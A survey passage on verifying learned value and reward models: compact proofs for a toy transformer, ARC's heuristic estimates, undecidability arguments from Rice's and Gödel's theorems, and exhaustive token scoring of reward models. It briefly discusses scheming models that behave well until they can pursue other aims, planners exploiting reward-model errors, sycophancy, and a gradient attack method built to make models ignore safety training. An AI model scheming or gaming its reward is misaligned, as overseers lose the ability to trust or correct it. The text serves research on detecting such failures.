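A rough calculation shows how far the worst-case error can exceed the typical error. Each entry in a product of two matrices that share a dimension of 32 is a sum of 32 terms. If every term has an error of the same size but random sign, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about √32 ≈ 5.7 times a single error. In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign, and the total is 32 times a single error. The worst-case error is therefore about 5.7 times the typical error after one multiplication and about 180 times after three.

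Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) give the largest difference within a row of the remainder as about 1.8 when computed exactly. Bounding one part of the product gives about 5.7, and applying the bound repeatedly through the whole product gives about 97. In the paper, this kind of simplification reduces the guaranteed accuracy to a trivial level.

The errors mostly cancel in the real model, but a proof has to show why they must, and it isn't enough that they look random. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason for the cancellation.

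### A measure of understanding or a negative result

Gross and colleagues present their proofs mainly as a way to measure understanding. An explanation of a network is harder to grade than to write. A correct and detailed explanation should let someone prove a tighter bound in the same number of steps, or the same bound in fewer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this view, treating compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

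Some of the evidence supports their claims. They counted the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour once a proof's assumptions about its structure are granted. Brute force assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. They also found that the bounds were tighter for models whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern. In the strategies where this trend was clearest, closeness to the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

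But the model has only 8,320 parameters, so even the shortest proofs leave at least about half that many numbers unexplained. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the model.

On a more pessimistic reading, the result is close to negative. Specialists needed 102 strategies to make the required computation grow slightly slower than cubically, even for a toy transformer on a toy task, and the guarantees fell to 70% or less. Doing the same for a leading language model would take far too many resources, so engineers would do better to verify the conventional software around a network than the network itself.

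Adding layers is a bigger problem than growth with the cube of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and lists of 1,000 items, the cubic formula gives around 10^21 operations, fewer than training a large model requires. But the formula holds only if each number contributes its own separate term. With a second layer, numbers can affect one another before they reach the output, so the argument about 20 and 35 no longer works. The Topos Institute slides list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

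The pessimistic reading is convincing for large language models but less so for a value module, which designers could limit to one layer and a small vocabulary. They would still need a specification as clear as "output the largest number".

### Attempts to go further

Later work has extended the method to other small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) cites two follow-ups by overlapping groups of researchers. One studied networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, and the paper reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. According to the paper, the main bottleneck is that someone must write a new proof by hand for every model and task.

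The 2026 paper tries to remove that bottleneck with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of shared features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. The program would go through the model layer by layer and bound the difference between the real activity and the crosscoder's description of it:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

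Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 102. The researchers obtained no meaningful bound for the full language models they studied, although they did for individual layers of one type.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features, which make their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for interaction. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, this raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to each unit from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This should make future bounds tighter, but it has not yet produced a guarantee for a whole model.

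### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' project, but it considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it must allow for every way a network's parts could interact, even by accident. Proving that there is no hidden pattern is notoriously hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, but nobody has proved it.

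ARC's substitute for a proof is a heuristic explanation. It starts by assuming that the parts of a network are unrelated, corrects for every relation that somebody has pointed out, and gives a best estimate. If somebody finds another relation, the estimate changes.

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this to a model that finds the largest of ten numbers. His program follows the calculation from input to output. It summarises the possible values of each quantity by ten representative ones, and usually treats quantities as independent when combining them. It estimated that the model gives the right answer an average probability of 99.992%, and the true figure was 99.990%. For lists of ten numbers, Gross and colleagues' cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 91.4%, though they measured accuracy slightly differently.

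A proved lower bound can be far too low but never too high. The estimate is much closer to the truth, but it can be too high, which is the dangerous kind of error. When Wu made 100 damaged versions of the model by adding random noise to its parameters and repeated the exercise on them, his estimates were on average 2.5 percentage points too high.

An explanation that misses a connection can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare disaster. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10^−18. Random testing would need about 10^18 samples to estimate this directly, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if the explanation has missed a connection and the three conditions always occur together, the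 true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC therefore needs a way to tell whether an explanation has missed anything. Its proposed measure, surprise accounting, adds the information used by the explanation to the surprise that remains. Take a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs "true". It has 2^8 = 256 possible inputs, so with no explanation the surprise is 256 bits, one for each output that could have been "false". Noting that the last gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time on random inputs, uses 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noting that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other uses 23 bits and leaves no surprise, since a statement or its negation is always true. If the total matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation.

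Unlike a proof, an explanation in ARC's sense need not be something anyone can check. It may be as large and unreadable as the network, and the program that uses it may have to do so without verifying its claims. ARC hopes to build the explanation alongside the network during training, so that it records structure as the structure forms. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, a critic doubts that this would reliably capture scheming, in which a model behaves well only until it has an opportunity to pursue other aims. Scheming contributes nothing to the model's measured performance, so the explanation would have to cover it while ignoring countless other details that are also irrelevant to performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions.

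The method's strongest mathematical support so far concerns untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) estimates the average output of networks with random parameters without running them on any input. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, these estimates outperformed sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The paper also proves a bound on the average error for sufficiently wide networks of a related type. The bound averages over all random choices of parameters, so it doesn't guarantee a small error on any particular network. It also doesn't cover trained networks, whose parameters are far from random.

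Small trained networks remain difficult to understand. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of them, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and handles lists of three numbers. Another has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. It is about a twentieth the size of Gross and colleagues' transformer, but it processes the list one number at a time and passes its results through the same units at every step, which makes the calculation much deeper. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as random sampling does.

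## What Rice's theorem rules out and what it does not

Gross and colleagues and ARC both found that reasoning about particular networks takes a lot of computation. Several other papers argue that nobody could verify alignment in general, even with unlimited computing power. Most of them rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953.

### No checker works for every program

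Rice's theorem is about what programs compute. It covers any property of this behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "ranks heating first whenever the sensor reads below 19 °C". According to the theorem, whether a program has such a property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every possible program. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

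The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. It would loop forever if the prediction was that it would finish, and finish otherwise.

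Now suppose somebody claims to have a checker that recognises every correct thermostat module. Let T be a correct one. To find out whether some program P finishes on an input w, an engineer writes a new module, Q, which takes two steps:

1. Run P on w and ignore the result.
2. Rank the two actions as T would.

If P finishes, Q gives the same rankings as T and is correct. If P runs forever, Q never ranks anything and is not correct. Checking Q would therefore determine whether P finishes. No program can determine this for every P and w, so the checker cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the general proof. Some properties, such as "never ranks a harmful action first", are true of a program that never answers. For these, Q imitates a module that lacks the property instead of T.

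The theorem rules out only a checker that accepts any program, always returns yes or no, and is never wrong. A sound but incomplete verifier, which sometimes returns "unknown", is still possible. It could leave Q uncertified, because a thermostat doesn't need to run an unrelated program first.

### Systems built from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that somebody has already written the intended values as a "judge", a program that takes a model's input and output and returns true or false. This removes the specification gap and leaves the question of whether a model satisfies the judge on every input. To show that no verifier can settle this for every model, they describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then makes the verdict wrong, by giving an output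 that the judge rejects if the verdict is "aligned" and only outputs that the judge accepts if it is "misaligned".

The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), acknowledges that it rephrases established theorems. It adds the recommendation that developers start from a few parts they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, rather than train an arbitrary model and then try to verify it, because the theorem concerns arbitrary models.

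That last condition is hard to meet. In the consequence engine, adding up several people's scores broke the rule that a fall is worse than a collision.

Melo and colleagues' simplest construction is a filter that runs a judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. The final output always passes the judge's check, provided the model and the judge both halt. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is then writing the judge. The filter also needs an acceptable replacement for every input. In collision avoidance, no single advisory could be the replacement in every encounter, because each of the five is wrong in some encounters.

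Halting matters because the judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A language model that stops after a fixed number of steps always halts, but an agent program that calls the model repeatedly may not. The researchers suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also suggest a utility function U = R − C, where R is the reward for the state the system reaches and C is a penalty that grows until it exceeds every possible reward.

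The counter guarantees halting, whereas the cost only makes stopping attractive and works only if the planner responds to it. Their two conditions on C don't even ensure that stopping becomes attractive. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and the cost after t steps is 12 − 12/(t + 1). This cost always rises, and it exceeds 10 after the fifth step. But by step 99, one more step adds only about 0.001, so a system with a reasonable chance of gaining 10 points would continue. The exponential cost they propose for practical use avoids this, because the cost of one more step eventually exceeds any reward.

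### Finite machines of every size

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not solve the verification problem. He considers artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean a system that can run any program and rewrite itself. He uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem as well as Rice's theorem. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So whatever formal system engineers choose, it may be unable to prove that some safe AI systems are safe. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also combine Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable.

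His argument about finite machines uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run ending in a halt, and some finite structure satisfies it exactly when the program halts.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, because there is no largest machine and a search through ever larger ones never ends. But he accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite structure is safe, and a value module of fixed size on a known device is such a structure.

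Exhaustive search can still be infeasible. His example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer that examined a billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10^27 years to examine them all. He derives a trilemma from these results: no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at the same time.

The trilemma applies to verifiers of unlimited scope. Even Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out a proof that covers every size of one particular design. Dennis and colleagues' model checker explored the consequence engine with exactly four actions, but the hand argument that the engine never allows an avoidable fall depends only on the scores, so it also holds for four million actions.

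### A rule table and an arbitrary program

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) treats undecidability and intractability as separate kinds of impossibility. No general procedure can answer an undecidable question, even with unlimited time, whereas an intractable question has a procedure that takes too long. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) contains results of both kinds. Checking alignment on every input is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard for feedforward networks, which calculate once from input to output and stop. Katz and colleagues found much the same for ReLU networks.

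A value module could be a table that lists a score for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about an outcome, such as whether a person falls. The table would have 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries and, at one byte per score, take up about a megabyte. A computer that checks a billion entries per second can compare every score with the specification in about a millisecond.

The computer can also check properties that compare entries. Suppose every "yes" makes an outcome more harmful, and an engineer wants to confirm that more harm never improves the score. The computer compares each pair of entries that differ in one fact, which takes 20 × 2^19 ≈ 10.5 million comparisons, or about a hundredth of a second. Comparing every pair would take about nine minutes. The same loop works for any table of this size, so a verifier for these tables can be sound, complete and fast.

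Suppose an arbitrary program replaces the table and reads the same 20 bits. For all but one combination, it looks up the score in the original table. For the remaining combination, it searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it gives a deadly outcome the best possible score. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is that no such number exists.

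This program is a few lines long and has only a million possible inputs, but verifying it would require settling the conjecture. Running it can't verify it, because a search that has found nothing so far may still find something later. Somebody may eventually prove the conjecture and so verify this program, but Rice's theorem means that no single method works for every program of this sort.

A full test is practical only if the module has a small set of inputs and halts on every one. Suppose the engineer makes the module stop and return a fixed, cautious score if it has not finished after a million steps. A full test then takes at most about 10^12 steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second, and gives a definite answer.

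Any computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so questions about its behaviour are always decidable in principle. This doesn't help in practice if there are too many states to check. Melo and colleagues contrast the 2^1,000,000 states of a million-bit memory with 2^80, which they regard as tractable. Checking even 2^80 states would take a billion computers two weeks if each checked a billion states per second.

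Many learned modules always halt but have far too many inputs to test individually. The 11-by-11 greyscale image in Michaud and colleagues' grid task has 968 bits at one byte per pixel, which allows about 10^291 images. A verifier has to check whole groups of images at once, as Reluplex does. If it fails, it is because the computation needs too much time or memory, not because the problem is undecidable.

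### The hardest module and the hardest input

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments that alignment is impossible, one of which is about how hard it is to check that a policy is safe. It proves that this check is coNP-complete for policies flexible enough to compute any true-or-false function of m input bits. A single unsafe input proves a policy unsafe, but no known method can always confirm safety quickly.

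Like Katz and colleagues, he proves this by translating a logic problem. He turns a formula with m variables into a policy that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its variables' values.

If a system has 2^m possible inputs, a single unsafe input gives an error rate of 2^−m, so tolerating only a lower rate is the same as tolerating no errors. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most 10^−9 from high-impact systems, and claims that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

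His theorem doesn't support that claim. The tolerance of 10^−9 is below 2^−m only when m is 29 or less, and a computer that runs a billion tests per second can try all 2^29 inputs in about half a second. For larger m, the theorem doesn't cover that tolerance. Random sampling may be enough there, since three billion random inputs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10^−9.

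Yao argues that average error rates are misleading for capable systems, because such systems search for the rare inputs where safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want a guarantee about every input to a value module, since a planner that maximises the module's score may find and exploit its errors. But the argument does not extend to every possible module, because the "worst case" in his theorem is the hardest policy to check, and engineers can choose a design that is easier to check.

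Großmann claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in general even for a fixed target, and that achieving it would not be enough to prevent harm. To support the second claim, he cites several hardness results, including one that verifying even simple properties of an idealised type of transformer can require exponential memory. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. Gross and colleagues' proofs are compatible with all of this because they cover one small architecture and one task.

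His claim that alignment is not enough applies even to a perfectly verified module. He cites a study of predictive policing in which sending more police to an area increased the crime recorded there, so the system sent even more police. This can happen even when the records are accurate wherever the police go. A proof about how the system scores areas would not reveal this feedback loop.

### Modules that keep changing or keep running

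A certificate covers only the version of a module that was checked. Gumbau Mezquita claims that, for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own code, no algorithm can determine in advance whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He argues this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "the next change will not alter whether this program is safe".

His own example reveals a gap in the argument. He counts a program as safe if it returns an output for every input, and each change produces a program that returns an output for at most one input. Anyone who knows that the program is safe now can therefore predict that the next change will make it unsafe. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe in the first place.

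The claim does hold for some other kinds of change. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers question 1 correctly, and the next change makes it answer question 1 with the answer it would have given to question 2. We can know that the program is safe now without knowing its answer to question 2, and no procedure can work out that answer for every program.

Engineers can avoid the problem by limiting what can change. For example, a thermostat might learn its owner's preferred temperature, while fixed code keeps the learned value between 15 and 22 °C. If the thermostat ranks heating first whenever the reading is below the learned value, it will rank heating first at every reading below 15 °C, however often that value changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to systems that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, but he considers the lost capacity for self-improvement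 a drawback. This drawback may be minor for a value module, since few people would want it to rewrite its own objective without limits.

He also argues that supervision by other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs auditing. Proof-carrying code can avoid this by requiring the system to supply a proof of safety with each change, which a small, fixed program then checks. Checking each step of a proof is much simpler than finding the proof or understanding the whole system. But he points out that the system can't make a safe change if the proof is too complex.

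Rice's theorem is a more serious obstacle for a module that scores plans by running a simulation, or external code, until it finishes. No tool can correctly judge every module of this kind. Limiting the number of steps makes the module's behaviour decidable again, but any plan that needs a longer simulation then receives a default score, which somebody has to choose.

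## Scoring every one-token answer with ten reward models

A reward model stops after one pass from input to output, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent testing it on a finite set of inputs. If the prompt is fixed and answers are limited to one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), the set is small enough to test completely. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They borrowed the idea from Bruce Dawson, who recommended testing mathematical functions on every 32-bit floating-point number.

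### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which scores every token that could come next in a text. They replace its last layer with one that gives a single score for the whole text. The score is r = w · h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant.

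The training data are comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, following guidelines that often mix several aims, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two answers' scores into a predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

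The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 4 is neither good nor bad by itself. The ten models' average scores in the one-token test range from about −30 to about 17.

Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls the reward signal in this process "at best a proxy objective".

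### Every token in the vocabulary

Christian and colleagues took nine models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and added the leaderboard's best model with 2 billion parameters. The largest model has 27 billion. Four of the ten started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers had each of the ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's about 128,000, including fragments of computer code, emoji and blank spaces. The ten models produced about 1.8 million scores in total.

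Two of the models came from the same developer, and their rankings look quite different:

| | Gemma model, 2 billion parameters | Llama model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | "LOVE", 4.56 | "freedom", 3.36 |
| Others near the top | "felicity", "wonder", "hope" | "life", "imagination", "opportunity" |
| Typical of the bottom | Violent crimes, slurs, profanities | Fragments of code |
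| Lowest score | A word for sexual violence, −9.63 | ".assertFalse", −11.4 |

The Gemma model also ranks "sonder" above "hope". A writer coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

The ten models' rankings were positively correlated but varied considerably. Models close together on the leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly, and sharing a base model also made rankings slightly more similar. Together, these two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in how similar the rankings were.

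### What the scores are sensitive to

In every model, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. This is partly expected, because few tokens are sensible answers to the prompt. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked at words that psychologists have rated as positive or negative. Scores rose with positivity. In eight of the ten models, they rose faster among positive words than among negative ones, so the score gap between a good word and a very good one was larger than the gap between a bad word and a very bad one.

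When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher and the pattern reversed on average, so the models distinguished more finely among the negative words. Only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. People similarly attend more to the attractions when asked which of two holidays to book, and more to the drawbacks when asked which to cancel.

Christian and colleagues worry that asking "which response is better?", the usual question in preference data, makes reward models insensitive to differences between harmful answers. They did not test this by training a model on the opposite question.

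Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the two sets of scores are not simply opposites.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was statistically significant in all ten models for the "best" prompt, eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence that reward models overvalue common words is therefore fairly strong for "worst" and weak for "best". The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the base models, which learned to predict common words.

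### Words for groups of people

Some of the lowest-scoring tokens were words for minority groups. In the Gemma model, a word for Black people scored near the bottom, along with words for killers and massacres. In the Llama model, a word for gay people had the second-lowest score.

The right score for such a word isn't obvious, since the name of any group of people is an odd answer to the question. But a later search of the Gemma model found that answers containing a word for Jewish people scored extremely badly on both the prompt for the greatest thing ever and the prompt for the worst. The model seems to penalise the mention itself, since a model that only rated the group as bad would have given the word a good score on the second prompt.

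Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear unusually often in the answers people reject as unsafe, so the model learns to avoid the words along with the abuse. The same problem has occurred in hate-speech filters with words such as "Muslim" and "mosque". The explanation is plausible, but the developers documented their training data too poorly for the researchers to confirm it.

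### Comparison with human rankings

To find out whether people share the models' rankings, the researchers used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) and asks "Which do you rank higher?" The site had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. It combines these choices into one ranking with the Elo system from chess, which, like the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts each result from the difference between two scores.

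The paper gives the number of items as 7,530 in one place and 7,350 in another. The first is probably right because it fits the reported average of 479.4 comparisons per item.

The researchers had the ten models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between a model and the human ranking was 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The average between two models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

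Some of the largest differences were these:

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | About 203 | 6,591 |

Five models had "Unconditional love" as their top item, another had "Sports bra", and another had the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

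The human ranking is a useful independent check, but it can't be treated as the correct ranking. The site's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and "rank higher" is a vaguer question than "greatest". Some items also had very few comparisons; the rapper Mac Miller had six, while "Evolution" had 3,195. These problems are less likely to explain the result for "Black people", because the gap is more than 6,000 places and agrees with the result of the one-token test.

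### Complete coverage without a specification

Because the one-token search is exhaustive, it establishes some facts with certainty. For example, no single token gets more than about 4.56 from the small Gemma model as an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt. This holds only under the conditions of the test, including its numerical precision. The published scores rise in steps of 1/32 near 4 and 1/16 near −9, which suggests that the model ran in a coarse 16-bit number format. Several words tie at exactly −9.5, and more precise arithmetic might separate them.

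But none of these facts shows that the model encodes the intended values, because nobody has specified whether "love" should score higher than "freedom", or by how much. A complete list of scores lets researchers notice things they would not have thought to look for, such as the penalty on the names of minority groups, but they still have to judge whether any score is an error.

A partial requirement would change this. Suppose a developer decides that capital letters alone should hardly affect a score. The small Llama model gives "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 0.97 means that people are predicted to prefer the capitals about 72% of the time, so the model breaks the requirement. A program could check every other word in the vocabulary the same way. If the model had passed every check, the developer would have verified only that requirement,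 and only for one-token answers to this prompt.

### Two tokens are already too many

Real answers often have hundreds of tokens. Gemma's vocabulary allows 256,000² ≈ 6.6 × 10^10 two-token answers and 256,000³ ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 three-token answers. At 1,000 answers per second, a computer would score every one-token answer in about four minutes, but it would need about two years for the two-token answers and more than 500,000 years for the three-token ones.

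For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had developed to find text that makes language models ignore their safety training. The method starts from an arbitrary string, such as a row of x's. It uses the network's gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, to suggest which tokens to replace. It then tries the suggestions and repeats the process, keeping the number of tokens fixed.

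This search quickly found answers that scored higher than every one-token answer. The small Gemma model gave scores above 9 to "LOVE" and "LIFE" when they appeared with asterisks, which mark bold type. The best one-token answer had scored 4.56, so a complete search of one-token answers doesn't show how high two- or three-token answers can score.

Longer results were often ungrammatical. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. A high-scoring answer to the question about the worst thing ended "This famous response WINS!"

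Like Gladman and colleagues' search of two-input functions, this method gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. The group's next paper calls these longer answers "near-optimal", but the search can't show how close to optimal they are.

### Values inherited from the base model

The two models that scored love and freedom differently came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, so the data could not explain the difference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced it to the language models the developer had started from.

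They first checked that the result was not a quirk of one prompt. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of concern. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst, both differences reversed.

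The original language models differ in the same way. To show this, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward function. If one model gives a token probability p and the other gives it probability q, then log q − log p measures how strongly a reward would have to favour that token to turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens distort this measure, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

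score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

For example, a token whose probability rises from 10^−12 to 10^−9 has a log difference of 6.9, although neither model is likely to print it. Its weighted score is about 0.000000003. A token that rises from 10% to 50% has a log difference of 1.6 but a weighted score of 0.48.

The researchers scored all 85,517 tokens that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model share. "Freedom" ranked first, and only a formatting mark ranked below "Love". They then compared Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters with Llama models of up to 70 billion, and "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings.

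The researchers also trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap, but reward models trained from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. A Gemma and a Llama reward model from another developer differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that developer's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

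Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, but developers who train two models on the same human choices presumably intend them to encode the same values. These experiments show that the choice of base model also affects the values they encode. The one-token search only revealed an oddity, which the researchers could then investigate with controlled experiments.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

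Other researchers look inside reward models instead of listing their scores. The score is w · h + b, and h is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, so they can calculate exactly how many points each layer adds. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) did this for two of the ten models above. The last few layers contributed most in one of them, and the final layer stood out in both.

Nadaf then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a different answer, and measured how far the score moved. Replacing the components that contributed most to the score did not move it the most. In one case, the last layer's main component added 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing the output of the first layer's main component moved the score by about 30 points. One reason is that a change in the first layer alters the input to every later layer.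 Nadaf compared only one pair of answers for each of three qualities per model, so the exact figures mean little, but they do show that an exact breakdown of a score need not identify what the score depends on.

Several projects try to break scores down into features that a person can name. They use sparse autoencoders, which are like crosscoders but cover only one layer of the model. *SAFER* (2025) searches a reward model for safety-related features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the features into the reward model so developers can adjust their weights. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from a trained model's behaviour, then writes it as a scorecard with a fixed weight for each feature.

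Such a scorecard resembles the short list of weights in Brown and colleagues' test. But the features only approximate the model's activity, and researchers name each one by looking at the answers that activate it most, so a name may not fit every answer that activates the feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for explanations that are easier to test. It asks a language model to suggest features, such as needless length or prestigious wording, that a small edit could add to or remove from an answer.

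*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with right answers, which the one-token search lacked. A correct solution to a school maths problem should score higher than an incorrect one, regardless of length. All five models, including a leader on a newer version of RewardBench, broke this requirement to some extent. An older model favoured long solutions, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised correct solutions for being long. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

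To correct such a bias, Fein and colleagues average h over answers with the unwanted feature and over answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then remove that direction from every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

For example, if h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). With weights w = (0.5, 1) and b = 0, the score falls from 5.5 to 4, losing the 1.5 points that came from the unwanted feature.

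This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and in some models it also reduced a preference for answers in certain list positions. Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy on the newer RewardBench only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing one direction could not reduce sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, without side effects. For example, it made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by taking questions on which a model ranked the right answer first and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

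## Learned rewards with small average error and large losses

Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models are wrong on ordinary test questions. A reward model that is rarely wrong can still produce a bad policy, because the policy learns to give the answers that score highest, and some of those scores may be wrong.

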